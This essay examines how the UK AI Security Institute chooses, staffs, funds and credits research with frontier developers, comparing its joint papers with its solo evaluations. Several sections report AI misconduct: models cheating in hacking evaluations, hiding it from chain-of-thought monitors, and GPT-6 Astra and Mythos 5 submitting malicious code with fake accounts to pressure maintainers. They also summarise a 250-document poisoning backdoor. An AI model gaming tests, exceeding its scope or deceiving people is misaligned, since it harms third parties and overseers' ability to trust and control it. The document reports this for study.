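The poisoning study has the best-documented origin. In their list of author contributions, Souly and colleagues credit Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI and Oxford with the experiments that led to the core hypothesis, that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Neither worked for Anthropic. The list doesn't include the date of these experiments or who first suggested working on poisoning.

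AISI's website also lists a project, *Feasibility of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks during Pre-Training & Fine-Tuning*, as "Work in progress". Its abstract describes attackers who alter "a small portion of the training data". The finished paper argued that the proportion hardly matters, so AISI probably wrote the entry before the team had its main result. But the entry has no date and names no authors or partners, so it doesn't show whether AISI had the project before Anthropic joined.

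The Anthropic researchers had also worked on the subject before. Nicholas Carlini led a 2023 study on poisoning datasets collected from the web, and Javier Rando published work the same year on planting backdoors through human feedback. Both co-wrote the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the gibberish attack. The hypothesis therefore came from the two British public bodies, and the attack used to test it came from earlier work by researchers who were at Anthropic by the time of the joint study. This looks more like a collaboration between specialists in a small field than research commissioned by a company.

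The debate paper seems to have begun with Geoffrey Irving's move to AISI. He had worked on debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras before the 2025 paper, and he kept working with them from AISI while they were at Google DeepMind. Less public information is available about the chain-of-thought paper. Its joint first authors worked at AISI and Apollo Research, which suggests that no developer led the writing, but it isn't clear from this who proposed the subject.

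AISI published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, before any of the three joint papers appeared. The agenda covers poisoning, both as a way for outsiders to take control of an AI agent and as a problem that needs better detection and defences. It also covers filtering pretraining data and the conditions under which chain-of-thought monitoring may fail. On debate, AISI was optimistic about solving the obfuscated-arguments problem, expected a solution to need strict assumptions about stability, and planned to look for ways to relax them. The paper with Google DeepMind came out the following month with a solution of just this kind, so the project must have been under way, with most of the result already found, when AISI published the agenda.

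A paper's match with AISI's research agenda is weak evidence that AISI chose the question independently. The agenda has eleven research areas, ranging from fraud to the statistics of model testing, and almost any paper on AI safety would fit one of them. Companies may also have influenced the agenda. AISI writes that its work on autonomous systems draws on "regular discussions with frontier developers", and it describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs". The match does make it less likely that partners pulled AISI into subjects it had no interest in.

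The emphasis changed in one case. In its agenda, AISI wanted to prepare for a time when chains of thought are limited or unreadable, while the joint paper two months later argued for keeping them readable. It isn't clear that this position suits companies better, since some of the training methods and designs the paper warns about could save them money.

### Subjects agreed with Google DeepMind and Microsoft

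The two later partnerships announced their research subjects in advance. On 11 December 2025, AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* named monitoring chains of thought and the effect of AI on economic activity as two initial areas of joint research. The company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), published the same day, listed both and added "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still acts against a person's wellbeing.

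AISI introduced its list with the word "include", so the two announcements don't contradict each other. Isaac and Larter write that the third subject would build on work in which Google DeepMind had helped define the field, so the company had some reason to advertise it. But the subject is difficult for a company that sells a chatbot, because the research could find that the product harms its users. AISI had also planned work on people's emotional bonds with AI systems seven months earlier, so the subject's absence from AISI's announcement is probably weak evidence of who wanted it.

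In May 2026, AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* listed the same research topics in almost the same words: methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how conversational AI interacts with users "in sensitive contexts". Microsoft says it will share what it learns, but unlike Google DeepMind, it doesn't specifically promise joint publications with AISI.

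| Partner | Subject | Announced by | Closest item in AISI's May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring chains of thought | Both | Where such monitoring may fail |
| Google DeepMind | Effects on the economy | Both | Economic risks from changes in the labour market |
| Google DeepMind | Social and emotional effects | Company only | Emotional bonds with AI systems |
| Microsoft | High-risk capabilities and safeguards | Both | Dangerous-capability tests and safeguard analysis |
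| Microsoft | Conversations in sensitive contexts | Both | Advice from AI on health, relationships and careers |

Neither agreement seems to have produced a joint paper so far, judging by *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI's incomplete list of its posts. The revised debate paper doesn't count, because that project began well before the memorandum. A year is not long for new research, especially if it involves experiments on people or the economy, and Microsoft's agreement is only seven months old.

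AISI has also published on related subjects without naming either company as a partner. In February 2026 it described a pilot study, conducted with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. In April it published research on how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, and in May a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. AISI evidently didn't need a developer's agreement to start on these questions. The Google DeepMind partnership could add access to the company's own models and data, which Isaac and Larter promise. The agreement can be judged by whether that access produces findings AISI could not have reached alone.

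### What AISI finds when it publishes alone

AISI's joint papers contain fewer unwelcome findings about the partners' products than its other work does, as would be expected if partnership leads AISI to choose comfortable questions. None of the three joint papers reports a fault in a product that a partner was selling at the time, while AISI published several such findings without developer co-authors in the second half of 2026.

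In July, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. In the evaluations, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set limits. AISI counted an action outside those limits as cheating if the model took it as a shortcut to the goal, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. An automated monitor reviewed the models' reasoning and actions, but it may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats the results as a lower bound.

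The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates of attempted cheating in 475 runs of each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI asked about these actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

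This study is also relevant to the joint chain-of-thought paper. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI concluded that reading the chain of thought is not enough to detect cheating. This is consistent with the joint paper, which never claimed that a monitor would catch everything. AISI's study adds a measured failure of the method in named commercial models, which the joint paper lacks.

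In September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other programs depend on. AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. It used other language models to simulate the whole environment so that nothing could reach a real system. AISI asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

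Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack on a simulated project outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra invented identities to submit the code, and sometimes used more fake accounts to post supportive comments. AISI also tried a clearer prompt that prohibited everything it did not expressly list. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, this cut full attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. AISI warned that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

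The finding is awkward for OpenAI, whose system card at launch described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, because AISI set Astra a hacking task and OpenAI mostly looked at ordinary programming. But OpenAI's account alone would have given readers no reason to expect AISI's result.

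### The Mythos 5 investigation

The most telling case involves some of the people who wrote the poisoning paper. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in July 2026, models it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

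Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation, which is also a reason to take the Astra result seriously.

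Three of the six authors, Alexandra Souly, Xander Davies and Robert Kirk, had written the poisoning paper with Anthropic a year earlier. That collaboration evidently didn't stop them from publishing a critical account of one of the company's most capable models.

Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. It reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Because Anthropic and AISI published separately, readers can see this disagreement, which a joint report would have had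 to settle or blur.

However, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the companies' filters, so the incident was also a failure of its own security. AISI therefore had some interest in focusing the investigation on the model's alignment, which inevitably draws some attention away from that failure, although it did publish the incident report and a separate account of its security changes. Anthropic, in turn, had some interest in focusing on AISI's part of the problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first response called for a wider discussion of how evaluators can test such capable agents safely.

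AISI researchers have also criticised the companies' research for making models look too dangerous. In the summer of 2025, they argued that studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer, relied too heavily on anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* includes a defence from researchers behind Anthropic's experiment in which models resorted to blackmail. The chain-of-thought paper, which has five Anthropic authors, appeared that summer.

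### Why the joint papers look different

| Work | Developers among the authors' employers | Models tested | Reports a fault in a developer's current product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, June 2025 | Google DeepMind | None | No |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring, July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | None | No |
| Poisoning, October 2025 | Anthropic | Purpose-built models, Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo | No |
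| Cheating, July 2026 | None | Three OpenAI models, two Anthropic models | Yes |
| Astra simulations, September 2026 | None | Three OpenAI models | Yes |
| Mythos 5 investigation, October 2026 | None | Mythos 5 and others | Yes |

The contrast is less damning than it looks in the table. The bottom three rows were chosen because they are critical, and AISI has also published plenty of work alone that contains no criticism of anyone, including software tools and statistical methods. The two groups are also different kinds of research. A theorem about debate can't reveal a fault in Gemini. Finished products are naturally studied through evaluations, which AISI normally publishes under its own name. AISI may do general research with companies and test products without them, which is a sensible way for a testing body to divide its work.

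The poisoning study is the only joint paper that could have included a partner's product but did not. Anthropic employed three of the study's authors, but the only commercial closed model in the experiments was GPT-3.5-turbo, an ageing model from its competitor OpenAI, which took no part in the study.

The main question was about pretraining, which nobody can study with a finished model. For the fine-tuning tests, the team needed models that outsiders could train, so it used Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo. Other researchers can also repeat the experiments with these models, which they could not do with a model that only Anthropic can train.

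Access alone doesn't explain why the experiment didn't use a Claude model. Anthropic could have fine-tuned one itself, and Amazon's cloud service had let customers fine-tune an older version, Claude 3 Haiku, since 2024. A Claude result would have added little to the science, because the experiment measured a general property of fine-tuning and there is no reason to expect Claude to be an exception, but it would have produced a very different headline. It is not known whether anyone considered using Claude and decided against it.

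The study does not examine whether Anthropic's own data collection would let 250 planted documents through, which would have been a more uncomfortable question for the company. Answering it would mean passing harmless marked documents through Anthropic's real filters and counting how many survived. Only Anthropic could allow that, and it would have a legitimate security reason to keep the results private, since they might help attackers. The study's finding is about the whole industry and concerns Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic.

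Three papers are also far too few to establish a pattern. Suppose that a share p of all the joint papers AISI might write would report a fault in a partner's current product, and that the three existing papers are a random sample. The chance that none of them does so is

(1 − p)³

If half of such papers would report a fault, there is a one in eight chance that none of three would. That chance falls below 5% only if the share exceeds 63%. The three existing papers are therefore compatible with anything from a complete taboo on criticism to fairly regular criticism. They also aren't a random sample, since they all date from five months of 2025 and more than one may come from the same group of colleagues. The critical reports all date from 2026, so some of the difference could also come from models becoming more capable of alarming behaviour.

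The sample includes only published papers, so it leaves out projects that never happened, which is where steering by companies would have its main effect. A company might decline an idea, or an AISI researcher might not propose it because they expect the company to refuse. The critical findings show that AISI will publish bad news about companies it depends on, but it could still choose easier subjects when it works with them.

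### Shared careers and shared money

The people involved have often worked for both AISI and developers. Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind, and Korbak apparently left AISI for OpenAI. Souly had already co-written a widely used jailbreak test in 2024 with Scott Emmons, who later worked on Google DeepMind's measure of legible reasoning. The poisoning paper lists Rando under both Anthropic and ETH Zurich.

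The movement of staff between AISI and frontier developers helps to explain why joint papers exist, since people tend to work with colleagues they know and trust. It could also narrow the questions researchers study. Someone who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to antagonise it, and people with similar training tend to find the same problems interesting. But a former employee may also know where a company's weaknesses are. There seems to be no public count of how many AISI researchers come from frontier developers or leave for them, so these effects are plausible but unmeasured. The Mythos 5 investigation is evidence against the simplest form of the concern, that researchers will avoid antagonising developers, because its authors put their names to it.

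AI research as a whole has moved substantially towards industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and industry's share of the largest AI models from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These figures measure who has the people and the computers, and researchers who need either will tend to choose questions that a company is willing to support.

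In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the subjects of safety research at five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, with those at six American universities. They examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, taken from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The researchers also found large gaps in work on persuasive or addictive features and on the use of AI in medicine and finance.

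AISI's joint papers fit that description fairly well, since all three concern how developers train and supervise their models. The agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft also cover subjects that concern users and workers (emotional effects, sensitive conversations and the labour market), but no joint paper has yet addressed them. Papers on those subjects, especially ones that examine the partners' own chatbots, would be better evidence about whether developers steer the choice of questions than anything published so far. The preference for training and supervision could also have come from AISI, whose mission is national security and severe harm.

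Developers also help fund research that AISI supports elsewhere. The Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme, had raised over £27 million by February 2026, including about £5.6 million (roughly a fifth) from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Microsoft also contributed, and the programme supported 60 projects in eight countries. AISI, the companies and many independent researchers all consider alignment neglected, so the money may well pay for work that AISI would have wanted anyway. However, it still makes part of AISI's influence over the field depend on companies whose models it tests.

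Research on other industries has drawn on stronger evidence. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies from fields such as medicine and nutrition. Nineteen compared the subjects of sponsored and unsponsored research, and found that industry favoured questions about products and activities it could sell. Seven others used internal company documents, and found that companies had deliberately tried to move whole fields towards questions that supported their legal and political positions. The AI studies, like any comparison of AISI's published papers, are closer to the first kind. Evidence of the second kind would have to come from project proposals and correspondence, including ideas that a partner turned down.

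## Who did the work, on whose computers, and who was credited

The poisoning paper by Souly and colleagues ends by stating what each of its 13 authors did. Four belonged to AISI, three to Anthropic and six to the Alan Turing Institute. Two of the AISI authors, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, also belonged to Gal's group at Oxford, and Javier Rando of Anthropic also belonged to the university ETH Zurich. Anthropic's researchers ran by far the most expensive experiment.

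### Who ran the experiments

Rando designed and ran the pretraining of the 72 models, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones, both at Anthropic. The statement lists nobody from AISI or the Turing as running this experiment, which produced the figure of 250 documents. The paper's best-known result therefore comes from work by Anthropic's staff.

Alexandra Souly of AISI designed and ran most of the other experiments, in which the team continued training Pythia and fine-tuned Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo. Four Turing researchers, including Vasilios Mavroudis, helped with design and analysis and ran various experiments for the appendices, though the authors don't specify which ones.

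AISI led the overall project, with Davies and Robert Kirk in charge. Kirk also led the writing, to which everyone contributed, "especially" Rando. The senior advisers were Kirk and Gal of AISI, Carlini of Anthropic and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute.

| Part of the work | Main people | Employers | Computers named in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early experiments behind the hypothesis | Chapman, Davies | Turing, AISI and Oxford | None |
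| Pretraining of 72 models | Rando, advised by Carlini and Jones | Anthropic (Rando also ETH Zurich) | None |
| Continued training of Pythia | Mostly Souly | AISI | Baskerville |
| Fine-tuning of Llama | Mostly Souly | AISI | None |
| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | Mostly Souly | AISI | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| Project leadership | Davies, Kirk | AISI (Davies also Oxford) | Not applicable |
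| Writing | Kirk, with all authors | AISI, with all partners | Not applicable |

Authors agree contribution statements among themselves, and nobody outside checks them. The statements also leave out a lot. This one leaves out who could see the raw results of the 72 training runs, but it is specific enough to show how much the finding depends on Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff ran all the pretraining from scratch, and the figure of 250 and the comparison between model sizes depend on their work. They did not run the Pythia, Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments, and in each of those the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. AISI's part of the work therefore supports that principle without Anthropic's results, but it doesn't support the figure of 250, which made the headlines. There is no sign of anything wrong with the 72 models, but AISI's name on the paper doesn't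 mean its staff produced every result.

### Which computers they used

The acknowledgements list two public computing systems. The Pythia models were trained and evaluated on Baskerville, which the University of Birmingham operates. The authors also thank the team behind Isambard-AI, a much larger machine at the University of Bristol, but don't say which experiments ran on it. DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, funds Isambard-AI. The authors acknowledge unspecified support from "His Majesty's Government" too.

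The paper doesn't say whose computers were used to train the 72 models, and neither does Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic writes that "we trained" the models, which could mean the company or the whole collaboration. It also explains that the cost of computing had kept earlier studies of poisoning small.

The 72 models were most likely trained on Anthropic's own computers, but the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic's staff ran the experiment, and the paper connects Baskerville only with Pythia. The paper also names the training software for Pythia and explains how the original settings were matched, whereas for the 72 models it gives the numbers of parameters and tokens but not the number of layers, the learning rate or the software. A company using internal code would have reason to leave these details out, though they may simply have seemed unimportant.

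Rando's second affiliation adds a little more doubt, because the paper doesn't make clear whether he did this work for Anthropic, ETH Zurich or both. But the acknowledgements don't mention a Swiss computer, and both his advisers on the experiment were at Anthropic.

There is also some evidence that the poisoning work used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, which marks a year since the machine's launch in July 2025, includes the work among ten projects and describes a "study using Isambard-AI" that found that model size barely mattered. Taken literally, this means the 72 models were trained there, since only those experiments compared sizes. But the article is promotional and covers the whole paper in two short paragraphs, and the researcher it names, Souly, ran the other experiments. Isambard-AI more plausibly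 ran some of her fine-tuning, for which the paper names no computer.

### Could AISI have trained the 72 models itself?

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, as a rule of thumb, so each of the largest models needed about 2 × 10²² operations. The same calculation for every combination of model size and amount of text, with nine models for each, gives a total of about 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

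Turning operations into machine time requires a realistic speed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion operations per second on each of their H100s, a type of GPU made by Nvidia. Some of those operations repeated earlier calculations to save memory, so they counted 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six. Corrected for this, the useful speed is about 402 trillion per second, and

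GPU-hours ≈ 6ND / (4.02 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

| Model size | Models trained | Operations per model | GPU-hours for all of them | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 27 | 0.02–0.09 × 10²¹ | 900 | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 27 | 0.2–1.0 × 10²¹ | 10,000 | 6% |
| 7 billion | 9 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 37,000 | 21% |
| 13 billion | 9 | 20 × 10²¹ | 126,000 | 72% |

The total is about 174,000 GPU-hours. A team with enough memory to avoid the repeated calculations might need only 125,000. These figures leave out failed runs, evaluation and any trial runs, so the real number could well be higher.

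Whether Britain's public machines could have supplied this much computing depends on the date, because Isambard-AI opened in two phases. TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reports that the first phase had 168 chips, and that almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on it between January and early June 2025. The 72 models would have needed more than all of those projects combined, or about six weeks of the entire first phase, which AISI could hardly have expected to get on a shared machine.

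The second phase raised the number of chips to 5,448, enough to do the job in about 32 hours. The UK government (2025) described the chips as H100s in a call for research proposals, so the speed from *Deep Ignorance* should be roughly right for them. Nobody gets the whole machine, but 500 chips would have finished the job in about two weeks.

After July 2025, this would have been a fairly ordinary request. Under the *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, a single project can apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. A Bristol team studying video of people's everyday movements has used 180,000, about as many as the 72 models would need. A project to build language models for Welsh, Irish and other British languages has used more than half a million.

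AISI was also well placed to get computing time on Isambard-AI. According to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*, AISI's parent department was to decide who could use the machine. In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, published on 17 July 2025, the UK government promised AISI guaranteed and dedicated access to public computing. The promise was valuable because public systems were, by the government's own account, "routinely oversubscribed".

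The poisoning paper came out less than three months later. AISI could have trained the models in that time, but only if everything had gone well. Nobody has said when Rando's experiment ran. If it ran in the spring of 2025, the public alternative was probably too small, although the roadmap mentions that some researchers had early access to new chips in the months before the launch.

AISI could also have rented commercial computers. The costs that Maiwald and colleagues gave in the protein study work out at about $3.30 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, the 72 models would have cost roughly $830,000, about 1% of the £66 million that DSIT allotted to AISI for the year. That is a lot for one experiment, but AISI could have afforded it if it had considered the question important enough.

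So AISI did not strictly need Anthropic's computers, if those are what the team used. It probably gained a faster start and avoided a large bill. Cost and computing limits also affected the paper's other experiments. Souly and colleagues say they continued Pythia's training instead of starting from scratch because of the cost of full pretraining. Each 300-step run took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, while training a single 13-billion-parameter model took nearly 800 times as many. When they put all the poisoned fine-tuning examples at the beginning or end of training, they tested fewer different numbers of examples because of "computational constraints". They also ran most of the largest GPT-3.5 experiments only once because of the expense.

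### How *Deep Ignorance* was different

In the filtering study, O'Brien and colleagues describe the computers they used in much more detail. They pretrained the models on a cluster of 128 H100s, under a contract worth $476,000 for the whole project, and each full run took about five days. They don't say who paid. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, donated those that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. Prime Intellect, another computing company, helped when the pretraining hardware failed. The attacks on the finished models ran on Isambard.

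Commercial support was therefore important here too, but neither CoreWeave nor Prime Intellect is a frontier developer, so AISI was not relying on a company whose models it needs to test. A GPU donor also has less influence over a paper than a co-author does, at least if it has no say in the writing.

Seven of the ten authors were from AISI, but EleutherAI led the most distinctive parts of the study. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea, and her colleague Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining. Stephen Casper of AISI led the work on competing safeguards and the attempts to break all of them. O'Brien and Casper each wrote much of the paper. In the poisoning study with Anthropic, the hypothesis came from AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. This suggests that AISI had more influence over the research question when it worked with Anthropic than when it worked with EleutherAI,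 a non-profit.

| What the work needed | Poisoning study | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Computers for pretraining | Host not named, probably Anthropic | 128 GPUs under a $476,000 contract |
| Other computers | Baskerville, Isambard-AI, OpenAI's fine-tuning service | GPUs donated by CoreWeave, Isambard |
| Existing models to experiment on | Pythia, Llama, GPT-3.5-turbo | None for the main experiments |
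| Existing models as tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and others | Llama models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Staff who ran the pretraining | Anthropic | EleutherAI |
| Software for pretraining | Not named for the 72 models | GPT-NeoX, which is public |

### What AISI needed from a partner

The two studies suggest that some forms of AISI's dependence on companies are much easier to escape than others.

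The poisoning study needed hardly any privileged access to models. Pythia and Llama are free to download, and GPT-3.5-turbo was available to any paying customer. Souly's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful questions for the fine-tuning tests and GPT-4o to judge whether the answers complied. Both were also commercial products, and the team could have used other models instead, so none of this work depended on special access to Claude.

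Ordinary customer access limited what the team could learn. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it reliably complied with harmful requests. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The service might train only a small set of added parameters, use a different learning rate or run on a much larger model. An OpenAI co-author might have explained the difference, which is one of the better arguments for joint papers.

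The software was probably replaceable too. If Anthropic trained the 72 models with internal code, AISI benefited from it, but EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX is public, and *Deep Ignorance* used it for models of 6.9 billion parameters. Souly's team also used it to continue Pythia's training. Scaling it to 13 billion parameters would have taken some engineering, but none that requires a frontier developer.

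People are harder to replace. In both studies, AISI staff fine-tuned and attacked the models, while someone from the partner organisation did the pretraining. The University of Bristol describes a similar third project, in which Geodesic Research, working with AISI, built language models from scratch on Isambard-AI to test whether training on stories about dangerous AI makes a model behave badly. They found that it does, and that training on stories about well-behaved AI has the opposite effect, even when those stories make up only 0.1% of the training data.

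Three projects are a small sample, and AISI may have staff who could have led the pretraining but were busy with other work. Still, the pattern makes sense for a testing body, which mostly needs people who are good at examining finished models. It also means AISI tends to need a partner when it studies pretraining, but the partner doesn't have to be a company whose products it tests, since EleutherAI and Geodesic could both do the pretraining.

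Carlini and Rando had helped to develop the gibberish attack, and few people had more experience with poisoned training data. AISI could have copied the attack from their published work, but it would have lacked their judgement about which tests were worth running. Access to that judgement may be the strongest reason for working with Anthropic, and it has little to do with the company's computers or models.

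The choice of partner also affected what other researchers can check. EleutherAI and AISI released their models, many intermediate versions, code and training data, but not the filtered pretraining data. Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the attacks or try new ones. Souly and colleagues do not offer their 72 models for download, so an outsider would have to pay for new pretraining runs to check the figure of 250.

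### Credit inside the paper

In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last is usually the most senior person responsible for the project. On the poisoning paper, Souly is first and Kirk is last, and both are from AISI. Researchers cite the paper as "Souly et al.", which names only a government employee.

An asterisk marks the first four authors as core contributors. Two were from AISI, one from Anthropic and one from the Turing. This fairly reflects the contribution statement, since Souly and Rando ran the two main groups of experiments and Chapman and Davies did the work behind the hypothesis. The authors don't say whether the order of the four means anything. Someone who valued the 72 models most could argue that Rando should have come first.

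The paper written with a frontier developer lists two government addresses for correspondence, for Souly and Kirk at DSIT. *Deep Ignorance*, written with a non-profit, lists no government address, although most of its authors were from AISI. Its addresses are for O'Brien at EleutherAI and Casper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper with the developer therefore looks more like an official government product than *Deep Ignorance* does, at least on its first page.

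Double affiliations let more institutions share the credit. Every Oxford author of the poisoning paper was also at AISI, but Davies and Gal put their Oxford group first in the list of partners when they announced the paper on the group's website. ETH Zurich had a similar claim to credit through Rando, who ran the largest experiment, but neither Davies and Gal nor Anthropic nor AISI named it as a partner.

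AISI's publication page for the paper, by contrast, lists all 13 authors without their employers. Visitors have to open the paper or the linked blog post to learn that three of them worked for Anthropic. This is probably just how AISI formats its website, but the omission is unfortunate because AISI's independence depends partly on who its co-authors are.

### How the partners announced it

Anthropic and AISI both credited the same three organisations for the study. Anthropic described it as a collaboration between its Alignment Science team, AISI's Safeguards team and the Alan Turing Institute. AISI called it "our work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute".

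The announcements differed greatly in length. Anthropic published a long account with charts, an explanation of the method and examples of the gibberish. AISI published a few paragraphs and referred readers to Anthropic's website or the paper for more. Davies and Gal also directed their readers to Anthropic's "full accompanying blog post". Anyone who wanted more than a summary but less than a technical paper would therefore have read Anthropic's account.

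In this case that helped readers, because Anthropic was more careful than AISI about the limits of the finding. But AISI could only guarantee the same care in future papers by writing its own full account. It had people who could have done this, since it led the project and the writing of the paper.

Journalists mostly presented the work as Anthropic's. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, credits only the company, although the article's first sentence names both partners. PC Gamer also began by saying that Anthropic had "found" the result, and mentioned the joint study in the next paragraph. Engadget's headline, *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*, is neutral, but the article introduces the work as a report that Anthropic had released. In *A small amount of bad data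 can 'poison' even the largest AI*, published in a Fortune newsletter, Nolan (2025) called it "a new Anthropic study", then named the other partners and interviewed Mavroudis of the Turing.

Two outlets put the British institutions first. The Independent's *ChatGPT and other AI models can be 'poisoned' to spew gibberish* describes a joint study by AISI, the Turing and "AI firm Anthropic". The Stack credited researchers from the Turing "and partners". The other four of these six reports lead with Anthropic. The six are not a random sample, but they include both general and specialist outlets.

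The simplest explanation is that reporters worked from the fullest account available. PC Gamer credits Anthropic's blog post with a sentence saying that 250 documents can create a backdoor regardless of model size, but Davies and Gal's announcement contains almost the same sentence. The partners must have shared text, or one copied from another, and a reader of PC Gamer would think the sentence was Anthropic's alone. Anthropic is also much better known than AISI, so its name makes a more attractive headline.

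AISI's staff hardly appeared in the more detailed reports. Nolan quoted only Mavroudis, and The Independent quoted Anthropic's post and a joint comment by Mavroudis and Hicks of the Turing. Neither quoted anyone from AISI, which led the project. AISI may have turned down interviews, or the reporters may not have asked. The following year, the University of Bristol's article credited AISI most prominently, with Anthropic and the Turing as its partners.

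### What each side gains from the other's name

A government co-author makes Anthropic's warning about AI security more credible. A company that publicises a weakness shared by the whole industry can look as if it is promoting itself or calling for rules that would hurt its competitors. Readers have less reason to suspect this when ten of the 13 authors work elsewhere and the correspondence goes to a government department. Some readers may wrongly take AISI's involvement as a government endorsement of Anthropic's products.

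The coverage also shows how a company can benefit from reporting a problem that affects it too. The Independent named ChatGPT and Gemini as models that attackers could poison and asked OpenAI and Google for comment, but it never mentioned Claude. Anthropic appeared only as one of the discoverers, although nothing in the study suggests that its models are safer. The journalists chose the examples, probably because more of their readers use ChatGPT. Anthropic begins its own post by pointing out that models "like Claude" learn from public text that anyone can write.

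AISI gained a larger study than it would probably have run alone, and a bigger audience for it. Its post announcing the work ended with an advertisement for researchers to join the Safeguards team. AISI pays far less than frontier developers, so the chance to lead a well-known paper with Carlini and other specialists is a real attraction. The Oxford group's page also ends with an invitation to prospective doctoral students.

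It is less certain that AISI needed Anthropic's name to get attention. Goldman's article on *Deep Ignorance* shows that a study with a non-profit could also reach the business press. The comparison is imperfect because that paper was about bioweapons, which is an alarming subject in itself.

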